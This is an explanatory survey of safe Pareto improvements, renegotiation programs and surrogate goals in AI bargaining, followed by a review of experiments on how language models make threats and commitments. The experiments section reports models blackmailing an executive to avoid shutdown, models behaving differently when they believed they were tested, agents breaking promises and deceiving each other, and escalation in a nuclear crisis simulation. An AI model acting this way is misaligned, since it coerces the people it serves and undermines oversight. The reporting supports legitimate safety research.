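An SPI leaves no one worse off if everyone adopts it. That doesn't show that each agent would choose to adopt it, because an agent's willingness to take part may change what others demand, and the others may want a different SPI or none. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes three ways in which taking part could backfire:

- Other participants may demand more, because a failed negotiation now costs them less.
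- Agents that don't take part may bargain harder against those that do.
- The parties may insist on different SPIs and end up with none. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem.

### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Symmetric Chicken shows how much damage higher demands can do. Suppose the drivers arrange that if both choose Dare, each gets a fallback worth 1 instead of a crash worth −9. If each still dares one time in six, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 2.94.

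But knowing about the fallback makes it less risky for a driver to Dare. Let v be the fallback's value to each driver when both Dare, and p the probability that the other driver Dares. Dare yields vp + 5(1 − p) on average, and Swerve yields 3 − 2p. These are equal when p = 2/(3 − v), which gives the symmetric equilibrium as long as v is at most 1. If v is above 1, Dare is better whatever the other driver does.

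| Value of the outcome when both Dare | Each driver Dares | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| −9 (the crash) | 1/6 of the time | 2.67 |
| −3 | 1/3 of the time | 2.33 |
| −1 | 1/2 of the time | 2.00 |
| 1 | always | 1.00 |
| 2 | always | 2.00 |
| 3 | always | 3.00 |

A fallback worth less than 2.67 therefore leaves both drivers worse off than no fallback would, if they take it into account when deciding how boldly to play. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care. A driver who foresees this will take part only if the fallback doesn't change the other driver's demands.

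### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build this condition into the programs that players submit in a program game. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway, and a rule that assigns a better outcome to each inefficient one. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

```
if the other program is not a renegotiation program:
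    play my default against it
else:
    X = the outcome if both defaults play each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on X:
        play my part of that improvement
    else:
        play my part of X
```

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which systems A and B negotiate over the values of a successor they will build. By default, A demands that its own values make up 50% of the successor's. B demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If they submit renegotiation programs instead:

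1. Each program finds that the other can renegotiate.
2. Each works out that the defaults would demand 130% between them, so B would set off the device.
3. Each proposes that both systems try to take over by force, without any doomsday device.
4. The proposals match, so the systems do that.

The agents still fight, but both prefer this fight to the device. Neither has lowered its demand, and B would have demanded 80% from a program that could not renegotiate. The fallback can also be much milder. Two states could honour the result of a simulated war, or hold a lottery for a territory, with each state's chance equal to its chance of winning the real war.

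DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by wrapping its default in a renegotiation program, if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. There are three cases. If the other program can't renegotiate, it responds to the wrapped program as it would have to the default. If both can renegotiate but propose different improvements, the outcome is the same as under the defaults. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as under the defaults. A player that breaks ties in favour of renegotiating will therefore always use a renegotiation program.

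### Proposing sets of outcomes

This result doesn't imply that the proposals will match. In the scheduling game, both players would like to replace the outcome in which they don't meet. But Player 1 may propose Slot 1 (worth 3 to it and 1 to Player 2) and Player 2 may propose Slot 2 (with these payoffs reversed), and then both still get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of outcomes. Player 1 can name Slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than Slot 1 for either player, which means accepting any improvement worth at most 1 to Player 2. If Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed, the best outcome the two sets share is Slot 3, which is worth 1 to each player. Player 1 gives up nothing by naming the larger set, because it still gets Slot 1 if Player 2 accepts Slot 1.

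When the sets share several outcomes, the programs need a rule for choosing an efficient one. The players don't have to bargain over this rule, because they can reach the same result under a different rule by narrowing their sets to that single outcome. They only have to pick the same rule, just as they have to write their programs in the same language.

### The Pareto meet minimum

In the scheduling game, each player gets at least 1, its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the combination of these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. Rabin showed that players who know each other's strategies can secure these payoffs by talking before a game. DiGiovanni and colleagues reach the same guarantee for players who may be wrong about each other.

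In ordinary bargaining, a player's least preferred efficient outcome is the one in which it concedes everything, so a failed negotiation leaves no player worse off than if it had conceded everything. For example, two nuclear powers avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

How much protection this gives depends on the game, as the earlier examples show.

| Conflict | Payoffs from conflict | Pareto meet minimum |
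|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: the assistants choose different slots | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric Chicken: a crash | −9, −9 | 1, 1 |
| Extortion: the threatener does the damage (threatener, target) | −1, −9 | 0, −4 |
| Pie with any division allowed: demands exceed the pie | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Demand Game: war | −3, −3 | −5, −5 |

In the extortion case, the target does as badly as if it had conceded, but the threatener gains nothing. The parties could produce these payoffs with a lottery in which nothing happens half the time, the target concedes 10% of the time and the threatener does the damage 40% of the time.

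The guarantee offers no protection in the last two rows. If the players can divide a pie in any way, conceding everything is as bad as conflict. In one efficient outcome of the Demand Game, an armed country overruns an unarmed one, which is worse for the loser than war. The guarantee therefore removes destruction that goes beyond total defeat, but not the ordinary losses from failing to agree.

In Chicken, the drivers could each get 1 on average by crashing one time in six and otherwise swerving. This is much better than a certain crash, but drivers who adapt their demands do worst in the first table when this is their fallback.

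Agents may do better than the guaranteed minimum, but they can't count on it. DiGiovanni and colleagues state in their published abstract that renegotiation guarantees no improvement on this minimum. Repeated rounds don't guarantee more, even though each round could start from the outcome of the last. In the proof, each player believes that the other will very probably accept almost any share in the final round. Each therefore concedes only a tiny amount per round, and both finish barely above the minimum.

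### Conditional offers and a flaw in the algorithm

A player can end up worse off by offering the fallback to everyone. Suppose Player 2 would have settled for an outcome worth 2 to Player 1 and 0.8 to itself. If Player 1's set also includes Slot 3, the rule for choosing might pick it instead, and Player 1 would get one point less.

Algorithm 2 in the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues avoids this by letting each set depend on the other player's program. Player 1's program works out the outcome the two would otherwise have reached. It then adds outcomes that raise Player 2 to exactly its guaranteed minimum of 1 and leave Player 1 at least as well off as in that outcome. Against the player in the example, it adds outcomes worth at least 2 to Player 1 and exactly 1 to Player 2. Against a player it would have clashed with, it adds outcomes worth at least 1 to Player 1 and exactly 1 to Player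 2, including Slot 3.

According to the main theorem, no player expects to lose by extending its set in this way, and if all players do so, each gets at least its guaranteed minimum. The theorem assumes that if opponents respond to the extension, they do so only by adding outcomes of the same kind to their own sets. The argument for this assumption is that the added outcomes give the opponent nothing to gain at the player's expense.

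Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, found a problem with that argument, and the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts his objection. The algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that opponent negotiates. In the scheduling game, Player 2 gets 1 if it accepts Slot 1, and the same if it refuses and Player 1 falls back to Slot 3. Player 2 therefore loses nothing by refusing, and would gain if Player 1 turned out to accept Slot 2. As a result, Player 1 may get 1 where it would have got 3, which gives it a reason not to extend its set.

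The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the assumption about opponents is much less believable for this algorithm. The suggested repair is to offer the fallback only to an opponent that doesn't negotiate harder because of the offer. Player 2 would then gain nothing by refusing Slot 1 because the fallback is on offer. The Center thinks the change looks straightforward, but as of its 2026 agenda nobody had formally confirmed that it works.

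### What the results assume about agents

Both results assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously, read each other's code accurately and know each other's payoffs. They also assume that each player treats its own choice as having no bearing on the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without simultaneous commitment, but the Center has not yet checked this carefully. An agent that moves first could influence the others by broadcasting its commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that the agent's willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information, such as how much it fears a conflict.

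The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation is harder to assess. If A offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against participants, B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But this deters B only if it looks closely at A's program, and B may deliberately avoid doing so because an agent whose demands depend on the details of other programs is easier to manipulate. B might instead follow a crude rule, such as demanding 70% from anyone who uses SPIs and 60% from everyone else. An agent facing many such opponents could do better by not taking part.

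*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, originally described the required beliefs as "mild". The July 2026 revision describes them as arguably strong.

Each agent must also be able to verify what the other program would have done in situations that didn't arise. A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% even if A had refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, B might have raised its demand from 60% because it knew that A would accept a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether surrogate goals could reduce how much agents have to verify. If a developer gave its system a surrogate goal and then let the system make all bargaining decisions, others might only have to verify the change of goal.

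### Two tests of whether demands have changed

An agent's counterparts will want some assurance that the SPI has not led the agent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two working definitions of that assurance.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known, before setting its demands, that the counterpart would not take part.

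In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But it chose 60% because it expected the counterpart to take part. If it had known the counterpart wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

In the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence because the players choose independently and each program uses the same default against everyone, but nothing ensures foreknowledge independence. The adapting drivers in Chicken also have participation independence without foreknowledge independence. When the fallback is worth 1, each submits a default that always Dares. Neither default depends on whether the other driver takes part, yet both drivers get 1 instead of 2.67. If one of them meets a driver who always Dares and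 won't renegotiate, they are certain to crash, whereas a driver who still Dared one time in six would usually have swerved.

Under participation independence, an agent loses nothing by agreeing to the SPI, given the demand its counterpart has already fixed. Foreknowledge independence prevents the prospect of an SPI from making conflict with non-participants more likely. The Center considers the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence unclear, though some researchers think the condition is important.

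It would also be hard to satisfy in practice. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will instruct an AI to manage their resources in 20 years. Because they expect to use surrogate goals, they make many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train AI systems. By the time the surrogate goal is in place, those decisions may have made the AI a tougher bargainer than it would otherwise have been.

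### Better than the default, but better than what else?

Oesterheld raised a separate problem in a post called "A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements". His theory with Conitzer compares altered instructions only with the default ones, so it doesn't explain why an agent should choose the altered instructions over every other strategy.

In the extortion example, adopting a surrogate goal is clearly better for the target than the default, but refusing all threats can be better still. A target that concedes half the time loses 6.5 on average by default, and 2 if threateners aim at its surrogate goal. If it instead visibly commits to refusing all threats, and only a share f of threateners ignore this and threaten it anyway, it loses 9f on average. Refusing is therefore better than adopting the surrogate goal and still conceding half the time if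 f is below 2/9.

One answer Oesterheld considers is to split the decision into parts, which he calls decision factorization. The target first decides whether to adopt the surrogate goal, then whether to commit to refusing, so it no longer has to choose between the two. If a threatener ignores the commitment but aims at the surrogate, the target loses nothing it originally valued. The surrogate goal has to come first, for the reason given earlier. This works only if the agent can keep the decisions apart, and an agent that plans ahead will find that difficult.

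DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap with a construction that applies to any program. If an agent finds a strategy it likes better than its default, it can put that strategy inside a renegotiation program instead of using it directly. Under their assumptions, the wrapped version is never worse in expectation. This gives an agent a reason to add renegotiation to whatever it was going to do, but doesn't determine which demand it should start from.

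### Kovařík's objection to the framing

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík objects that the usual description of SPIs unrealistically holds too much fixed. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, the principals already have their delegates and choose only the instructions, but in practice they often choose the delegate too. Someone who knows that a breakdown in talks will do little harm can hire a more aggressive lawyer. If both sides do this, they can no longer tell whether the SPI is good for them by comparing the same lawyers under two sets of instructions.

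Oesterheld replied that people might simply hire the lawyer they usually hire, and that in practice they can't easily tell how aggressive different lawyers are. The reply is most convincing when the delegate has other work to do. If a company uses one negotiating system for thousands of ordinary deals and an SPI applies to only a few of them, making the system more aggressive would lose the company some of the other deals. That risk doesn't restrain a state that builds a system for a single confrontation. The system's developer can also adjust its aggressiveness much more precisely than a client can by choosing a lawyer.

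Kovařík also argued that choosing an SPI may be as hard as the original bargaining problem. Oesterheld agreed that this is true of some games. In others, he replied, every SPI that leaves no room for further improvement greatly raises a player's payoff from at least one outcome, so the player has good reason to accept even the one the other side likes best. In Chicken, the drivers could replace a crash with outcomes worth (5, 1), (3, 3) or (1, 5). For each driver, the worst of these is worth 4 less than the best, but 10 more than a crash.

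But if both drivers insist on their favourite replacement, they are in another game with the structure of Chicken. Suppose they failed to agree on a replacement as often as they would have crashed in the original game, which is one time in 36. If the two failures were independent, they would crash less than once in a thousand games. The failures are unlikely to be independent, since drivers who have just refused to swerve will probably be stubborn about the replacement too.

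Kovařík noted that most of these objections already appear in the work he was criticising, and he aimed to examine them in more detail.

### How hard the choice between SPIs is

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured the selection problem in the 350,000 random games they used to find out how often SPIs exist. They treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the players fall back on the original game if they can't agree. They measured an SPI's value to a player by the player's average gain, counting each outcome that remained after elimination as equally likely.

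The table's first column of figures covers games in which both players can gain. The other two columns cover only the games in which the players' favourite SPIs differ, and give a player's average gain as a share of the most it could gain from any SPI.

| Method | Players have the same favourite SPI | Gain from the other player's favourite | Gain under the Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
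| Altered payoffs for delegates | 97% | 46% | 82% |
| Agreement on a single outcome | 65% | 14% | 67% |
| Plain token games | 61% | 15% | 68% |
| Token games with burning | 61% | 14% | 68% |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Token games with payments | 37% | 9% | 62% |

The methods that most often produce SPIs also cause the most disagreement over which SPI to choose. Payments let players shift gains from one to the other, so each player's favourite SPI leaves little for its opponent. Players who can alter payoffs but not make payments disagree little, partly because they have few SPIs to choose from, and in the Demand Game they had only one.

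Even so, a compromise gives each player more than half of its maximum gain on average under every method. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found similar results when they replaced the Nash solution with other standard ones. But agents that agree to be fair may still disagree about which standard of fairness to use, as the example of the two systems with different standards showed.

Real negotiations would probably be harder than in this calculation, which assumes that everyone knows what each SPI is worth to each player. That value depends on what the player expected to happen by default, and the player may hide or misstate this expectation. For example, a driver can claim that the other driver was certain to swerve, say that it therefore gains nothing from a replacement for crashes, and demand something extra for agreeing to one.

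### Does an SPI stop a commitment race?

An SPI that leaves demands unchanged doesn't remove the reason to commit first. If Player 1 removes its steering wheel in time, it still gets 5 and Player 2 still gets 1. The SPI changes only what happens if both players dare, whether because both removed their wheels or for some other reason.

In the one-round race described earlier, the drivers crash 5.4% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 2.35. If a fallback worth 1 to each driver replaced every crash, and the drivers kept behaving the same way, each driver's expected payoff would rise to 2.89. The race would do less damage but be just as likely to happen.

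If the drivers take the fallback into account, the race gets worse. A driver who commits gets 5 if the other waits and 1 if the other also commits. A driver who waits gets 1 if the other commits and, on average, less than 5 if the other also waits. Committing is therefore better if the other waits and no worse if the other commits, so both drivers commit and each gets 1. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, because each driver would commit only as often as it would have if crashes were real.

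Agents may also race over which SPI to use. An agent that visibly commits to accepting only its favourite fallback leaves its counterpart to choose between that fallback and conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues' set-valued proposals reduce the harm, because two agents that both insist on their favourites can still settle on the Pareto meet minimum if their programs include it. In the 60% case, this helps only if conflict would be worse for each system than giving up the whole resource.

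SPIs have one practical advantage over proposals for agents to delay their commitments. An agent in a hurry can lock in its demand for 60% and include a clause about what to do if the demands clash. Adding the clause doesn't delay the commitment or weaken the demand, so the agent gives up no bargaining power.

An agent has to think of a clause allowing for a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) before it commits, and a race gives it little time to do so. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use SPIs by default but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early systems, or the people overseeing them, might make crude commitments that leave no room for an SPI later. An agent that waits might also lose the chance to use an SPI, if agents have less reason to take part once one of them has moved.

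## What language models do with threats, commitments and safe Pareto improvements

No published experiment seems to put language models in a commitment race. In the closest studies, models make promises they can break, threaten each other in invented crises, or write programs that the other side can read. The stakes usually exist only in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about what a system would do if it could really lock in a demand.

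A direct test would be fairly easy to build. An experimenter could have two models play the one-round race in Symmetric Chicken, enforce their choices in code, and compare how often they commit with the 19% rate in the symmetric equilibrium.

### Promises that nothing enforces

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes Snowdrift, a game whose payoffs are ranked in the same order as Chicken's. For each combination of model, game, framing and treatment, 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing the number of rounds in advance. In one treatment, the agents exchanged simultaneous messages before each round. According to the paper, the messages stabilised play. But they were not binding, and a crash was mild, with a payoff of 0 compared with 1 for yielding to a daring opponent. With those payoffs, each player dares two-thirds of the time in the mixed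 equilibrium, compared with one-sixth in Symmetric Chicken.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke their stated commitments. All agents in a group ran the same model, from the GPT, Claude or Llama family.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners (the group splits a restaurant bill) | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol (a bar is pleasant only if few people go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
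| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer (one player must bear a cost for all) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |

None of the three was the most reliable in every game. Behaviour also changed within games. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, the GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. But they became less reliable over time in the volunteer game, which is the most like Chicken because each player wants somebody else to give way. An opponent would therefore have little reason to treat a model's announcement as a credible commitment unless something enforced it.

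*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit. The models played six games, each only once, and the researchers chose what each model promised. This gave every model the same opportunities to cheat, but a model may be less likely to keep a promise it did not choose. The experiment also can't show which commitments models would make if they could choose.

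Contracts are closer to real commitments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models bargain and can write contracts, in formal or ordinary language, that record their agreement for an outside authority. Models of various sizes did poorly in asymmetric settings. This matters for SPIs because the parties usually have to agree on an SPI beforehand, and one may gain much more than the other.

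### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

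Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as attacks, and after 18% of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

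All three models effectively refused to give in, yet they kept threatening each other. Neither side could bind itself or prove its policy to the other, so the models could only infer from past behaviour what an opponent would do. The result therefore doesn't show that commitments to refuse fail to deter.

Those inferences were sometimes badly wrong. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate this. If time pressure has this effect on a model, its calm behaviour in an ordinary test may be weak evidence of how it would act in a commitment race. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

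The games also suggest that credibility doesn't always prevent conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each copy was credible mainly in its restraint. With only one such game per model, these results are better treated as examples than as measurements.

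Schelling also pointed out that threats can work by creating a risk of disaster, and the simulation included a similar risk. It occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew this was an accident. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident turned into all-out war.

The instructions pushed the models towards confrontation. They gave one leader a risk-tolerant personality, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The sides also had no way to agree to replace war with a harmless contest if talks failed, so the simulation did not test SPIs.

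*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy so that countries also score points by keeping fewer armies. In experiments with GPT-4 and other models, welfare was higher when there was more communication. The paper also studied countries that set out to exploit the others. These results are too old to describe current models, but the game, unlike Project Kahn, lets agents benefit from disarming together.

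### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use, according to the post about the tests, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces as study material.

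Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this evaluation. That could be because they are better trained or because they recognise a well-known test. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of runs where it stated that it was being tested.

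These tests show that models have been willing to make threats without being asked. They show little about commitment, because the model did not have to commit to carrying out the threat and the executive had no chance to refuse. Exposing him would also have had almost no downside for the model, whereas surrogate goals are meant to deflect threats that leave the threatener worse off if carried out.

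### Programs that models write for each other

Conditional commitments work only if agents can tell what the other side's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless characters. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, a drawback for bargaining methods that depend on randomising, such as graded refusal.

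The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. Each agent wrote a program in each of ten rounds, and between rounds it saw its opponent's code and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not clearly outscore them. After the first round, the programs read their opponents' code less and relied more on the history of play.

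When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between the three types, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers always won. Neither game involves choosing between incompatible demands, and an agent could replace its program after every round. The experiment is evidence that models can use readable code to cooperate, but it does not show what they would do with a lasting commitment.

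*GENSTRAT* (2026) measured how much a model gains from reading its opponent's program. Across 160 deals, seeing the program raised the model's result by 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The opponent's program was fixed in advance, whereas in a commitment race the programmer would know that the other side could read the code and could therefore write a more aggressive demand.

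Language models may be able to prove how small programs will play, as well as predict it. Duclaux and colleagues proved how every pair in a library of eight programs would play, and a computer checked the proofs. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on Claude models wrote the others.

### Giving a model a surrogate goal

Of the experiments covered here, only those by Oesterheld and colleagues implement an SPI directly. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user, each with three versions of the threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him. In another, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money, and in the third, to spend the money on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers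 wanted the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the ordinary one.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. A second method fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means training it further on examples, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The third method used separate prompts for three steps:

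1. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten message.

The separation matters because a model might be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless to its user. The three-step method prevents this by keeping the surrogate threat out of the decision step. A fourth method used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting.

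The researchers also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these situations, a model with a well-behaved surrogate goal should act as it did before it had that goal.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Average change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |
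| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability, while the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step method was less successful with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite many of the threats, leaving only 55 scenarios.

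Some of the behaviour the models had to reproduce came from the prompts. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed the instructions to correct both problems.

The results show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat almost alike, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless one, because no threatener took part. A real threatener would also have to trust that the target was using the three-step procedure and would not switch it off when a threat arrived. The models are several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if a target could also fight back, for example by running its own advertisements against a smear campaign, it would be unclear how it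 should respond to a threat to burn money in the matching way. They suggest measuring instead how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test

In its agenda of April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes to look for cases in which current models clearly mishandle SPIs. It lists six kinds of failure:

- **Incompatible commitments.** The model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, perhaps because the user asked for one.
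- **Missed opportunities.** The model doesn't suggest or use an SPI where one is clearly advisable.
- **Misunderstanding.** The model has a definition in front of it but wrongly judges whether something is an SPI.
- **Bad reasoning.** The model understands the concept but, for instance, rejects an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
- **Overconfidence.** The model treats disputed questions in the theory as settled.
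- **Too little investigation.** The model makes a high-stakes commitment without looking into alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The tests would begin with conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later use richer environments, including Project Kahn and Welfare Diplomacy. The agenda links to one preliminary example of a failure, a proof of concept that doesn't show how common such failures are. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well findings about current models will apply to later ones.

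From using current models in their own research, its researchers also have the impression that the models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. There is no published error rate to support this impression, and it may not hold for models released since.

The Center is therefore building a benchmark of research tasks, such as finding and fixing mistakes in claims about SPIs or reproducing its unpublished results. It plans to keep the benchmark internal by default, partly because companies that trained on it might also improve their models' general conceptual reasoning.

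### How an SPI could become impossible

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls losing a future opportunity to use SPIs "lock-out" and distinguishes two forms. In implementation lock-out, an agent can no longer carry out an SPI. This would happen in the 60% case if a system built a successor that had to ignore any proposal made after the demands clashed. The successor might later see that both sides would prefer a less destructive contest, but it could not agree to one.

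A developer's safety rule can have the same effect. The agenda's example is a strict ban on value changes without human approval, which could stop a system from adopting a surrogate goal. The ban might be less of a problem if the system could answer surrogate threats with a concession-equivalent policy, since that requires no change of values. But another rule might forbid the binding commitment that such a policy may need.

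In incentive lock-out, all parties could still carry out the SPI, but at least one no longer has a reason to join. This could happen if a system has raised its demands because it expected the fallback to do little harm, or if its developer fixed its policy on threats before giving it a surrogate goal.

To learn when agents should commit to SPIs, the Center wants to work out which conditions for taking part are necessary. It also wants to collect possible lock-out scenarios and turn them into a short checklist for AI systems and the people who oversee them. It would drop the checklist if most of the risk turned out to come from commitment races in general, which a checklist could hardly stop, or from people and systems not knowing about SPIs. In that last case, adding good explanations to training data might be enough.

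### Would capable systems use SPIs anyway?

An AI system clever enough to fight a catastrophic war should also be able to see that both sides would gain from a less destructive one. It would have a strong motive to look for such an arrangement, and even a system with bad goals would have no clear reason to sabotage something that benefits it. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default. It still argues for acting now because the stakes are very large and general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain. Systems might also reach the right conclusion only after a conflict had begun.

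If the default is already good, however, a clumsy intervention could easily do more harm than good. Suppose SPIs would prevent disaster in 90% of dangerous conflicts without any help, and an intervention prevents it in a fifth of the rest. That adds 2 percentage points, but the gain disappears if the intervention also leads to disaster in slightly more than 2% of the conflicts that would have gone well.

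According to the agenda, this could happen if, for example, a model trained to be wary of commitments put off one that would have made an SPI possible. The Center therefore intends to focus on narrow, unmistakable errors and leave models' general bargaining style alone. It wants to share its findings with safety teams at AI companies and ask them for easy precautions before any demanding change to training.
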